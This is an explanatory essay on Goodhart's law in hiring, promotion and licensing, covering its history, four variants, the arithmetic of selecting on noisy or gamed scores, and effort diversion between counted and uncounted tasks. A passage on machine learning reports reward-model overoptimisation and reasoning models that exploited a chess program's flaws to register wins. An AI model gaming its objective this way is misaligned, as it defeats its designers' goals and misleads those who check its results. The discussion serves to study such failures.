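# When professional credentials reward the measure instead of the work: Goodhart's law in hiring, promotion and licensing

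## Why professions judge people by what can be counted

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart put it into words in 1975 when discussing monetary policy, but it applies wherever people reward a number in place of what it stands for. Professions do this routinely. Universities promote researchers who publish a lot, news sites track how many people open each reporter's stories, and licensing boards admit candidates who pass an exam.

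Suppose an archivist comes up for promotion with a file showing that they updated 4,000 catalogue records in three years. The file doesn't show whether those updates helped any historian or family researcher find a document, because the archive didn't track that and would have had trouble doing so. The committee has to base its decision on something, and the number of updated records is the evidence available.

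### The basic terms

A *goal* is what the profession or its public wants from the work, in this case an archive that people can use. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly, such as the count of updated records. A *credential* is a formal judgement that admits, ranks, promotes or renews a professional, and the *stakes* are what that person gains or loses depending on the proxy's value. *Validity* is how well a score supports what someone concludes from it about a person. The 4,000 updates are good evidence that the archivist was busy but much weaker evidence that the archive became easier to use.

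*Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy improves under pressure but the goal does not improve or gets worse. One cause is *gaming*, which means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not this breaks a rule. For example, the archivist could run a script overnight that changes the date format in a thousand records. Another cause is *effort diversion*, in which people move honest work from uncounted tasks to counted ones. An archivist who stops answering readers' letters to spend every afternoon on worthwhile corrections is not cheating, but the readers are worse off. People may also come to treat the measure as if it were the goal, which is called surrogation.

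Credentials affect careers at entry, promotion and renewal. Examiners or a hiring panel decide who may start, a committee compares candidates for promotion, and an employer or a board decides who may stay, often based on a record of recent activity. A licence is a credential in the narrow sense, because a person may not lawfully practise without one. A pageview target is a credential only in the broad sense, because it admits no one to journalism, though an editor may use it to decide whose contract to renew. Candidates face more pressure to raise their scores when they compete for one post, because every extra point that rivals do not have helps them. A candidate for a licence gains little from scoring far above the pass mark.

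### Why anyone uses a proxy

The simplest reason professions judge people by what can be counted is that they can't observe the real goal when they have to decide. The value of good research may take decades to become clear, the benefit of a clear catalogue is spread thinly over thousands of strangers, and often only another specialist can tell careful work from careless. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, a survey of failures of proxy measures from economics to ecology, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) identify three limits on anyone who tries to steer other people towards a goal. Two of these are legibility and prediction. Many goals are too abstract to observe, so the person in charge needs a signal that both sides can see, and designing a perfect proxy would require anticipating every consequence of every action.

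The remaining limit, the need to choose, applies most directly to promotion. A committee with one post and several candidates must rank one of them first. If its choices are to be consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, they imply a single scale, even if nobody writes it down. A committee therefore cannot avoid proxies by discarding the numbers, because if it relies on letters of reference instead, the warmth of the letters becomes the proxy.

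Numbers also appeal because outsiders can check them. The public, a funder or a ministry may suspect that professionals look after their own, and a specialist's assurance that a colleague is excellent does little to remove that suspicion. *The Costs of Accountability* (The American Interest, 2015), an essay critical of the culture of targets, describes how hard it is to argue against counting when people equate it with openness and its critics seem to be defending secrecy. It also grants that decisions based on standardized measurement are often better than those based on personal experience and expertise. A fair assessment of a flawed count compares it with the flawed judgement it replaced, including any favouritism in that judgement.

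In passages reprinted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern traces the wish to compare people on one scale to the University of Cambridge, which began to rate students by examination in the mid-1700s. A 1792 proposal called for a numerical mark on every answer so that the examiners could declare the best candidate Number One. Written papers also left a permanent record for inspection. Once people could measure performance, Strathern observes, they could set targets for it.

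### How the idea developed

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which sorts the failures the law describes into four types, notes that the American psychologist Donald Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart. John and colleagues trace related ideas back further, to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 work on bureaucracy.

In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), a paper on how governments could test their own policies, Campbell warned that officials who rely on social indicators will tend to make the indicators their goal, in place of the problems those indicators imperfectly reflect. His example was Chicago, where reported petty thefts shot up after a new police chief, Orlando Wilson, reorganised the force. Wilson had predicted the rise because his reforms included recording complaints that officers had been leaving out of the books. Murder figures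 barely moved; a killing is harder to leave out of the books than a small theft. Campbell concluded that some measures are more open to this kind of distortion than others.

Two years later, Campbell still treated the direction of the effect as an open question. *Methods for the Experimenting Society* (1991), the text of a 1971 talk, contrasts "dead records", which no one expects to draw public attention, with records that feed public decisions. Officials might keep the second kind more carefully, or more defensively. To test this, Campbell proposed visiting half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago, copying their records, and a year later comparing the quality of those records with that of records at agencies nobody had visited.

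By the mid-1970s Campbell had hardened his view. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a version of which he presented at a conference in Hungary in May 1974, contains what people now call Campbell's law. The more decision-makers use a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, illustrate both effects. Officers under pressure could raise the rate by failing to record complaints, which corrupted the statistic. They could also distort justice by offering a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including, as the sociologist Jerome Skolnick suspected, some the burglar had not committed.

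Campbell's remark on achievement tests, from the same paper, is closer to credentialing. In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, private contractors taught disadvantaged pupils for a fee that depended on gains in test scores, and an outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to particular test questions. Campbell held that such tests may be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value and distort teaching when the scores become the aim. He added that similar biases surround entrance examinations. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and he was confident of the law only for the United States. He also urged evaluators to refuse to apply their methods to individuals, as credentialing does, partly because people whose careers are at stake have the power and the motive to sabotage the evaluation.

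In the 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, Jerome Ravetz examined tasks with complex or subtle goals from the worker's perspective. The skilled people who carry out such tasks have purposes of their own, and they can satisfy the formal requirements while the task itself suffers. Ravetz located the danger in skilled work, where the person being assessed usually understands the job better than the assessor does, though he did not state a law about indicators.

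Goodhart's law came out of central banking. In 1971 Britain adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of his paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney, describes what followed as troublesome. Central banks in several countries were beginning to target a measure of the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart told the conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In a first-person account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation.

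The observation has more than one explanation. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years could have weakened any economic relationship, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had picked. Luck could explain some of that, because a measure picked for having the best record so far owes part of that record to luck, which does not last. Campbell had described the same problem for governments that launch a reform after an unusually bad year. Goodhart's preferred explanation is that people change their behaviour when the system of control changes. He adds that the authorities change theirs too, because they want to be seen to meet the target they set and may overlook manipulation of the figure by the people they regulate. A dean whose department is ranked by its publications has the same reason not to examine them too closely.

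Taken literally, Goodhart's sentence is too strong. Unintended Consequences quotes the economist Noah Smith, who offers hand-washing as a counterexample. People who washed their hands more had fewer infections, and this relationship held when governments pressed food workers to wash their hands, because washing prevents infection. If inspectors had rewarded signatures on a hand-washing log instead, the result might have been different.

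The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Keith Hoskin had written nearly the same thing a year earlier in a chapter on accountability. Strathern was writing about the audit of British universities, in which national bodies rated departments for their teaching and research. She added that the more examination performance becomes an expectation, the worse it gets at distinguishing between individuals. If every candidate is expected to have ten publications and does, the publication count no longer helps a panel choose between them.

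The four writers make different claims, which need different evidence. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, so to confirm it, someone must have measured both the goal and the proxy before and after the proxy became a target. Strathern's is about telling people apart, and scores that bunch together at the top are enough to support it. The second half of Campbell's law requires proof that the work itself deteriorated. This is the hardest evidence to get, because the profession turned to a proxy when it could not observe the results of the work. Ravetz's claim is about motive and skill, and testing it requires evidence of what people do when the formal requirement and good practice differ.

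### Regulator, agents, proxy and goal

John and colleagues fit all of this into one scheme with four parts. A *regulator* pursues a *goal* by influencing *agents*, the people or things that compete for what it hands out. The regulator cannot reward the goal directly, so it rewards or selects agents by a *proxy*. In the archivist's case, the regulator is the promotion committee and the agents are the archivists who want the post. In academic science, the regulators are funders and universities, the agents are researchers, the proxy is publication metrics, and the goal is good research.

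Their opening example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials who feared plague paid a bounty for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. Residents delivered tails by the thousand. Rats without tails began to appear in the streets, presumably left alive to breed, and some people took up rat farming. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats and the population surged. Even a better bounty might have failed, because the city's sewers suited rats so well.

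According to John and colleagues, pressure towards proxy failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy bypass the goal. Higher stakes increase the pressure. An archivist who describes an uncatalogued collection raises the count of records and makes the archive more usable. Helping a confused reader for an hour also serves the archive, but doesn't raise the count. A script run overnight can add a thousand records that help no one. If employers reward the count, archivists are likely to spend more time on such scripts, because actions that raise only the proxy often take less effort than actions that also serve the goal. John and colleagues also suggest that more complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, but acknowledge that this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

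This can happen without anyone scheming. A committee that promotes archivists by the number of edits they make will favour those who already liked batch edits, and after some years they will run the department, even if nobody changed how they worked. A code of conduct against gaming credentials would not prevent this.

Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. A proxy that is causally tied to the goal, as hand-washing is, cannot easily diverge from it. Where agents compete on relative standing, the result may be inflation, in which everyone's numbers rise and the regulator raises the bar. The ranking may remain informative, but everyone must do more to keep their place. John and colleagues also expect less divergence when the regulator is under pressure to get results. A firm that rewards the wrong thing may lose money and notice, but a promotion committee that picks the wrong archivist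 is seldom harmed by the mistake, and the readers who are harmed have no seat on the committee.

Six proxies recur across the professions, and each offers a shortcut of this kind.

| Proxy | Goal it stands for | Cheapest way to raise it without serving the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stock figures (items recorded as held) | Items that are there and usable when someone needs them | Leave lost, worn or obsolete items on the books |
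| Record updates | A catalogue in which people find what they need | Run a batch edit that changes a trivial field |
| Pageviews | A public that is well informed | Write a headline that promises more than the story contains |
| Citations | Research that others build on | Cite one's own papers, or trade citations with colleagues |
| Publications | Sound new findings | Split one study into several papers |
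| Exam scores | Competence in practice | Memorise the answers to questions likely to recur |

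## What happens when people are selected on an imperfect score

A score can mislead a selection committee even when every candidate is honest. All scores contain some error, and the people at the top of a list usually got there partly because of errors in their favor. How much merit the committee loses depends on the typical size of the errors, how rare very large ones are, and whether candidates can inflate their scores on purpose.

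### Four ways for a score to part from merit

The four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish often occur together. The mildest is *regressional* Goodhart, which comes from random error alone and affects every inexact measure. If a score equals merit plus noise, a committee that picks high scores selects for both merit and luck. Suppose 500 trainee pharmacists sit a final exam, and the top scorer happened to revise two of the topics the night before. That trainee is probably very good, but probably not as good as the score suggests.

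*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when very high scores arise in a different way from ordinary ones. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Among archivists who update between 500 and 2,000 catalogue records a year, those with higher counts may well be more diligent, but a count of 60,000 almost certainly comes from a script. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because ordinary scores show no sign of them.

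In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, but this does not improve the goal. Suppose a licensing board finds that nurses who attend more conferences make fewer mistakes, and therefore requires ten conferences for renewal. If the link exists because conscientious nurses both attend conferences and check doses carefully, the requirement will raise attendance without changing the number of mistakes. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more and starts to grade students on how many they ask, which will probably lead them to ask many pointless questions.

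*Adversarial* Goodhart involves people with aims of their own. A lecturer whose promotion depends on student ratings might give generous marks the week before students fill in the forms. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where people already had a conflicting aim from cases where the reward created one, as Hanoi's bounty on rat tails did.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the scheme's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as history, since Goodhart was describing people who changed their behaviour, and random error requires no such change. But random error still leads a committee to choose people with less merit, on average, than an error-free score would, and the arithmetic of that loss is the basis for the harder cases.

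### The arithmetic of the simplest case

Let G be a candidate's merit and M the score. Put both on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 1. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the score is unrelated to merit and 1 if the two agree perfectly. If merit and score together follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the expected merit of a candidate with score m is

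E[G | M = m] = r · m

To prove this, let e = G − rM be the part of merit that the score leaves unexplained. Its covariance with M is r − r × 1 = 0. Jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so e averages 0 at every score. The average merit of people who score m is therefore r · m.

If merit is normally distributed, a committee that could see it directly and chose the top 1% of applicants would get people whose merit averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the committee instead sees a score, which is merit plus independent noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the correlation between score and merit as r = 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of merit. If the two variances are equal, r is 0.71, and the merit of the top 1% by score averages 1.88 standard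 deviations above the mean. That is still better than about 97% of applicants, so the score selects well, though the people selected are less exceptional in merit than in score.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest variant to beat because a committee that knows r can apply Bayes' rule, which here means multiplying each score by r. This corrects the committee's expectations but leaves the candidates in the same order, so the same people get the posts, and the committee needs a better score to choose better people.

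Suppose candidates also differ in their skill at gaming the score, and that this skill is independent of merit and adds twice as much variance to the score as merit does. The total error now has three times the variance of merit, so r falls to 1/√4, or 0.5, and the expected merit of the top 1% falls to 1.33 standard deviations above the mean. Their average score, in the same units, rises from 3.77 to 5.33 above the mean. Of that 5.33, 1.33 comes from merit, 1.33 from luck and 2.67 from gaming. A dean who looks only at scores would conclude that the new recruits were better than earlier ones.

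Gaming also raises the risk of appointing someone with below-average merit. For a candidate who scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, that risk is about 0.4% without gaming and about 6% with it.

### Muddled information

The worked example takes the amount of gaming as given. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) explains where it comes from. In its model, each person has a *natural action*, what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a *gaming ability*, how easily they can do more than that. An observer sees only the resulting action and can't tell how much each contributed. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. Frankel and Kartik's slides for a follow-up, *Improving Information*, define gaming ability broadly enough to include skill at manipulation, desire for the reward and willingness to cheat.

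A simplified model shows why the stakes matter so much. Suppose each extra point of score is worth s to a candidate, and adding x points by gaming takes effort equal to x²/(2γ), where γ is the candidate's gaming ability. The candidate stops when the effort of adding another point equals its value, at x = sγ, so the score is natural performance plus sγ. If all candidates had the same γ, they would all add the same number of points, wasting effort without changing the ranking. Differences in γ distort the ranking, and higher stakes magnify their effect. The variance of sγ is proportional to s², so doubling the stakes quadruples the variance due to gaming.

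In the worked example, doubling the stakes while keeping the same exam paper would raise the gaming variance from two to eight times that of merit and reduce the expected merit of the top 1% from 1.33 to 0.84. Halving the stakes instead would raise their expected merit from 1.33 to 1.69.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to more observers can make the information worse for those who already had it. A hospital might learn a lot from an exam that only it uses. If every other hospital in the country starts hiring on the same exam, candidates have more reason to game it, and the first hospital learns less from the scores even though it hasn't changed its own procedure.

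The simplified version fixes the reward per point, but employers give less weight to scores they distrust. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, by Gans and Kominers, finds that when scores set wages or prices, making a heavily gamed measure somewhat harder to game can therefore increase gaming, because the market's trust in the measure grows faster than the opportunities for gaming shrink. The same improvement reduces gaming when a fixed number of places go to candidates by rank, as in promotion to a single post.

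In *Stakes and Signals* (2024), Reyes, Riehl and Xu compared similar Brazilian students who took the same standardised test for different purposes. For some it was a low-stakes exam that the authorities used to judge schools, while for others it decided admission to the country's top universities. When the stakes were high, the score gap between richer and poorer students widened, which fits the idea that wealthier families paid for preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at university.

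The formula allows for this if gaming skill and merit are positively correlated. With the variances from the worked example and a correlation of 0.5 between the two, r is 0.73, slightly higher than with no gaming at all. Above the break-even correlation of about 0.44, gaming helps the committee find the better candidates, because they tend to be the ones who gain the most points from it. Persistence and the ability to learn from a coach may help a student at university as well as in the exam. Many students may also not have tried very hard when nothing depended on the result, which would have added noise to the low-stakes scores.

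| What the score contains | Correlation with merit | Average score of the top 1% | Average merit of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit only | 1.00 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Merit and noise | 0.71 | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| Merit, noise and gaming skill unrelated to merit | 0.50 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| Merit, noise and gaming skill that correlates 0.5 with merit | 0.73 | 6.20 | 1.96 |

The widened income gap is still harmful despite the Brazilian result, because a poor student with no tutor can lose a place even when the score predicts better on average.

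### Why the tails of the error matter when selection gets harsher

With normal distributions, choosing a smaller share of candidates always raises their expected merit, but the score becomes less useful for ranking those selected. In the example without gaming, the correlation between score and merit is 0.71 among all applicants but only 0.30 among the top 1%. Manheim uses basketball as an example. Height helps, but the best few players among the very tallest people are unlikely to be the tallest of all. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses the term *benign* for cases where the correlation among those selected goes to zero while their merit keeps rising. A committee can therefore use the score to draw up a shortlist but should be wary of using it again to pick the winner.

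Whether stricter selection stays useful depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analysed several tail shapes. The comparison below applies their approach to a pool in which merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a randomly chosen candidate has an expected merit of 0.5. In every column the error is independent of merit and has the same variance, so the correlation between score and merit in the whole pool is always 0.71.

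| Share of candidates chosen | Average merit, normal error | Average merit, exponential error | Average merit, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Limit as the share shrinks to nothing | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The results differ because a candidate with merit 0 needs an error one point larger than a candidate with merit 1 to reach the same score, and the distribution determines how unlikely that extra point is. Under a normal distribution, it becomes relatively less likely as the bar rises, so poor candidates make up a shrinking share of those selected. Under an exponential distribution, each extra point of error is rarer by the same factor, which is about 32 in this example. Once the bar is above 1, the best candidates are therefore about 32 times as likely to clear it as the worst, and raising it further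 doesn't change the mix of people selected. Here the bar reaches that level when the committee takes about 28% of the pool, so taking a smaller share doesn't improve the average merit of those selected.

Under a power law, very large errors are much more common. In the last column, the chance of an error above a given size falls only eightfold when the size doubles. The best candidates are about 6.5 times as likely as the worst to clear a bar that admits 1% of candidates, but only 2.4 times as likely to clear one that admits 0.1%. When the bar is high enough, nearly everyone who clears it does so because of a very large error, and since these errors are equally likely for good and bad candidates, the committee is choosing almost at random.

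Among those who get through, the weakest candidates even score higher on average than the strongest. A weak candidate needs a bigger error to clear the bar, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a lot. In this example, the 1% bar is 2.15, and the weakest candidates who clear it have an average score of 3.2, against 2.7 for the strongest. A committee that gave its one fellowship to the highest scorer on the shortlist would do worse than one that chose from the shortlist at random.

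El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule from the power-law case that selecting a share smaller than √(1/r² − 1) can be counterproductive. For r = 0.9, this means taking no fewer than about half of the candidates, and taking only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They derived the rule for small errors, and it is too cautious for large ones. At r = 0.71 it would rule out selection altogether, but the table shows that merit under a power-law error is highest when the committee takes about a fifth of the pool. A safer conclusion is that a high correlation among ordinary candidates doesn't justify selecting only a tiny share of the pool.

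The distribution of merit also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that if merit follows a power law with a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes almost perfectly informative at the top. In a field where a few people are a hundred times as productive as their colleagues, an astonishing record is more likely to reflect real merit.

In all of these cases the committee does at least as well as a lottery. Selection can do worse only if the error depends on merit. Suppose that out of 1,000 candidates, five have seen the exam paper in advance. All five are one standard deviation below average in merit, and all get full marks. A committee that admits ten people takes these five and the five best honest scorers, whose merit averages about two standard deviations above the mean, so the group averages about 0.5. A committee that admits five people takes only the cheats, who average −1, while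 a lottery would be expected to average 0.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection on an imperfect score can lower expected merit without limit. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of merit, so checking only the mean and variance would not reveal the problem. Merit falls because the error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi give a related example in which low merit makes large errors more likely and selection drives merit to its minimum. In their example, merit falls faster when the error has a *lighter* tail, because a huge error is then even stronger evidence of low merit.

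### How much optimisation a proxy can stand

So far the committee has been choosing among people whose scores are fixed, but candidates work to raise their scores. Machine learning researchers have studied a similar situation, in which a system searches for ways to raise a number. In their experiments they can measure the goal as well as the proxy, which people in the professions can rarely do.

The best-known early curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of reward models, which are programs that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the imitation's score kept improving. They did not expect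 their results to capture adversarial behaviour, which their language models weren't capable of, and warned that the curves might break down for models that were. Models have since become capable of it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe experiments in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess program to register a win once they inferred that they couldn't win legally. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise a 2024 theoretical result about a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. If the reward has a heavy tail, there is always some behaviour that earns an enormous proxy reward and only a small penalty while doing little for the true goal.

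In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a result they call Goldilocks' law, about agents that pursue a proxy containing only limited information about what their designer wants. Under the paper's conditions, a very capable agent that pursues such a proxy without restraint produces a catastrophe, meaning an outcome clearly worse than if it had acted in ignorance. An agent under weaker pressure to optimize the proxy can do better than acting in ignorance, however little information the proxy contains.

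The formal model starts from the best behaviours available to an agent that knows nothing, then lets the agent shift towards behaviours that score well on the proxy. A parameter λ sets the optimisation pressure, and a penalty grows as the agent moves away from its starting point. When λ is close to zero, the gain in the true goal is about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the goal across the starting behaviours, so a small first push improves the true goal whenever that covariance is positive. Further pushes move the agent towards unusual behaviours, where the relationship may no longer hold. The theorem also requires that some starting behaviours are better than others, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to gain.

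Under Goldilocks' law, for any limit on information, some combination of proxy and pressure beats the baseline. The law does not identify the right level of pressure or guarantee that a given proxy has one. It assumes a finite number of behaviours and outcomes, which rules out the heavy-tailed rewards that make the penalty fail in the 2024 result.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because that would require knowing the tail of the error distribution. The error is the difference between the proxy and a goal that nobody has managed to write down. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should set a limit on optimisation before signs of trouble appear. A profession is in a somewhat better position, because it can compare the scores of the people it appointed with their later work. But it seldom learns how the people it rejected would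 have done, and by the time it can make the comparison, candidates may have found new ways to game the measure.

### What carries over to human candidates

The normal model suits some credentials well. In a 200-question exam without cheating, the error is the sum of many small pieces of luck, so it is close to normal. The maximum mark also limits how much luck can raise a score. Counts such as pageviews have no maximum, and one story that spreads by accident can bring a journalist more readers than a year of careful reporting. Large errors are therefore probably far more common in pageviews than in exam marks. The normal model also fits exams less well when questions leak, because leaks raise marks most for those who knew the least.

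Professions also rarely select as harshly as the theorems assume. Choosing one of 300 applicants for a post selects the top third of 1%, which is severe but still far from the limit at which merit under a power-law error falls to the average. Licensing is less selective. If an exam passes 85% of candidates, the expected merit of those who pass is only 0.19 standard deviations above the average for all candidates in the noise-only example, and 0.14 with gaming added. Gaming therefore does little harm to the average at that pass rate, but it matters more for individuals near the pass mark and for how candidates spend the months before the exam.

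The selection formulas are for a fixed pool of candidates, but people respond to how they are selected. A credential with a reputation for rewarding gaming may deter people who dislike gaming from applying. Candidates also take time from other work to raise their scores. r does not measure that lost work, which economists study with a separate "multitask" model.

Some differences between human candidates and the optimisers in the machine learning results reduce the pressure on a proxy, and others increase it. A person has limited time, gets tired and may have scruples, so any one candidate applies only modest pressure, and Goldilocks' law gives some reason to expect modest pressure to do good. A surprise exam on a single afternoon leaves little room for optimisation, while a researcher has ten years to work on a publication record. But people have always been capable of the adversarial strategies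 that language models lacked in 2022, and they share what they find. A trick that one candidate discovers can be in a preparation course by the following year, and the pressure on the exam then depends on the whole preparation industry rather than one applicant's ingenuity.

The assumption that merit is a single quantity transfers least easily. Manheim points out that members of a committee may have different or even incompatible goals, so no measure correlates well with all of them. If half of a promotion panel wants a gifted teacher and the other half wants a prolific researcher, each half has its own G and its own r. Improving the score for one half may make it worse for the other. The panel would have to agree on what it wants before anyone could estimate how well the score measures it.

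## How effort moves to the part of the job that is counted

Working hours are limited, so professionals who spend more time on the part of the job that is counted have less for the rest. This can harm a profession even if every score is accurate and nobody cheats. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 essay, includes universities among its examples. Society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. Teaching prizes are few and bring little money, and poor teaching seldom has consequences. Publications also impress other universities, and good teaching is harder to document. Kerr concludes that professors act rationally when they concentrate on research, even at their students' expense.

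Kerr also describes the claims division of an American insurance company, which judged accuracy by the number of returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained if they were paid too little but usually kept quiet if they were paid too much. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations a patient had had, and writing to ask would have worsened the division's figures for prompt payment. New staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The annual pay rise did little to change this, though it did produce good attendance. Outstanding employees got 5%, almost everyone else got 4%, and even grossly negligent ones got 3%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise.

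Kerr's explanations include that managers like simple, quantifiable standards and that some parts of a job are easier to see than others. Another is hypocrisy, since the people who hand out the rewards may be getting what they really want. A university that praises teaching but promotes on research may care more about its reputation than about teaching, in which case the system works for the university but not for its students.

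Kerr's essay is a collection of examples that fit its thesis, so it can't show how common the problem is. Kerr also accepts that some employees do their jobs well without any formal reward. An explanation of why effort moves to the part of the job that is counted has to allow for these employees and show why a reward might change what they do.

### Two tasks and one person's attention

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and practice in writing and speaking. Standard economic models of pay included only one task, so they could not represent this objection.

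In the model's simplest case, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The builder divides their attention between speed and care, and finds an hour of each equally tiring. The builder will happily work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee, but needs extra pay to work longer.

Suppose the homeowner pays only the fixed fee. The builder works as many hours as they are happy to work and doesn't mind how those hours are split between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for the best mix. Now suppose the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time. Moving an hour from care to speed earns the builder money and takes no extra effort, so the builder moves every hour, however small the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the homeowner,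 so the best contract has no bonus, even if the homeowner can measure punctuality perfectly.

The result is this stark because the builder can swap hours between the tasks freely. In a more general version, the two tasks compete for attention only in part. If the employer can measure the counted task without error and can't measure the other task at all, the best reward for a little more counted effort is

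reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the counted and uncounted tasks. The C terms describe how the worker's cost of effort changes as they do more of each task, and their ratio is how much uncounted effort the worker drops for each extra unit of counted effort. Suppose an extra hour of counted work is worth £30, an extra hour of uncounted work is worth £40, and each extra counted hour displaces half an hour of uncounted work. The best reward is then £30 minus half of £40, or £10 an hour. If each counted hour displaces 45 minutes, the best reward is zero. If it displaces a full hour, the formula gives −£10, so the employer should discourage the counted work even though it is valuable. Error in the measure brings a positive reward closer to zero, because workers who dislike risk want compensation for pay that depends partly on luck.

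The ratio can also be negative. If preparing pupils for a test in basic skills makes it easier to teach them to reason, a teacher who does more of one will do more of the other, and the best reward is more than £30. The dispute over teachers' pay is therefore partly a factual one, about whether doing more of one kind of teaching makes the other harder or easier.

Holmstrom and Milgrom point to real contracts that fit their theory. American fast-food franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of their sales and kept the rest, while managers of nearly identical restaurants owned by the chain typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to the theory, franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, so they have reason to protect it even when each sale pays well, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it decline. Publications may likewise pay freelance writers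 by the word but give staff reporters a fixed wage. Researchers have since run an experiment on journalists' pay in a Kenyan newsroom.

A fixed wage keeps effort from moving to the counted part of a job only if nothing else depends on the count. For many professionals, a credential depends on it and creates the same incentive as a bonus. Professors usually have fixed salaries, but a promotion committee that counts their publications still gives them a reason to move hours from teaching to research.

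### How much a 40-hour week can lose

Suppose an archivist works 40 hours a week. Of these, c hours go to updating catalogue records, which the promotion committee counts, and u hours go to helping readers and caring for documents, which it doesn't. The value of the week to the archive is

V = 10√c + 20√u

Because of the square roots, each further hour on a task adds less than the one before. The split is best when an extra hour would add the same value to either task. This requires 5/√c = 10/√u, so u must be four times c. The archivist should therefore spend 8 hours on the catalogue and 32 on everything else, which gives a value of 28 + 113 = 141.

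If the prospect of promotion reverses the split, the catalogue gets 32 hours and everything else gets 8. Counted output doubles from 28 to 57, while total value falls by a fifth to 113. The committee sees only the rise in counted output and may conclude that its policy is working.

A weaker reward does much less damage. Suppose the archivist cares about the value of the work but also wants promotion, and so chooses hours to maximise (1 + k) × 10√c + 20√u, where k is the extra weight given to counted output. The last column of the table shows how many hours a week the archivist would have to work, dividing time in the same proportions, to produce the original value of 141.

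| Extra weight on the count (k) | Counted hours | Uncounted hours | Counted output | Total value | Weekly hours needed for a value of 141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 32 | 28 | 141 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 14.4 | 25.6 | 38 | 139 | 41.3 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 45 | 134 | 44.4 |
| 3 | 32 | 8 | 57 | 113 | 62.5 |
| Only the count matters | 40 | 0 | 63 | 63 | 200 |

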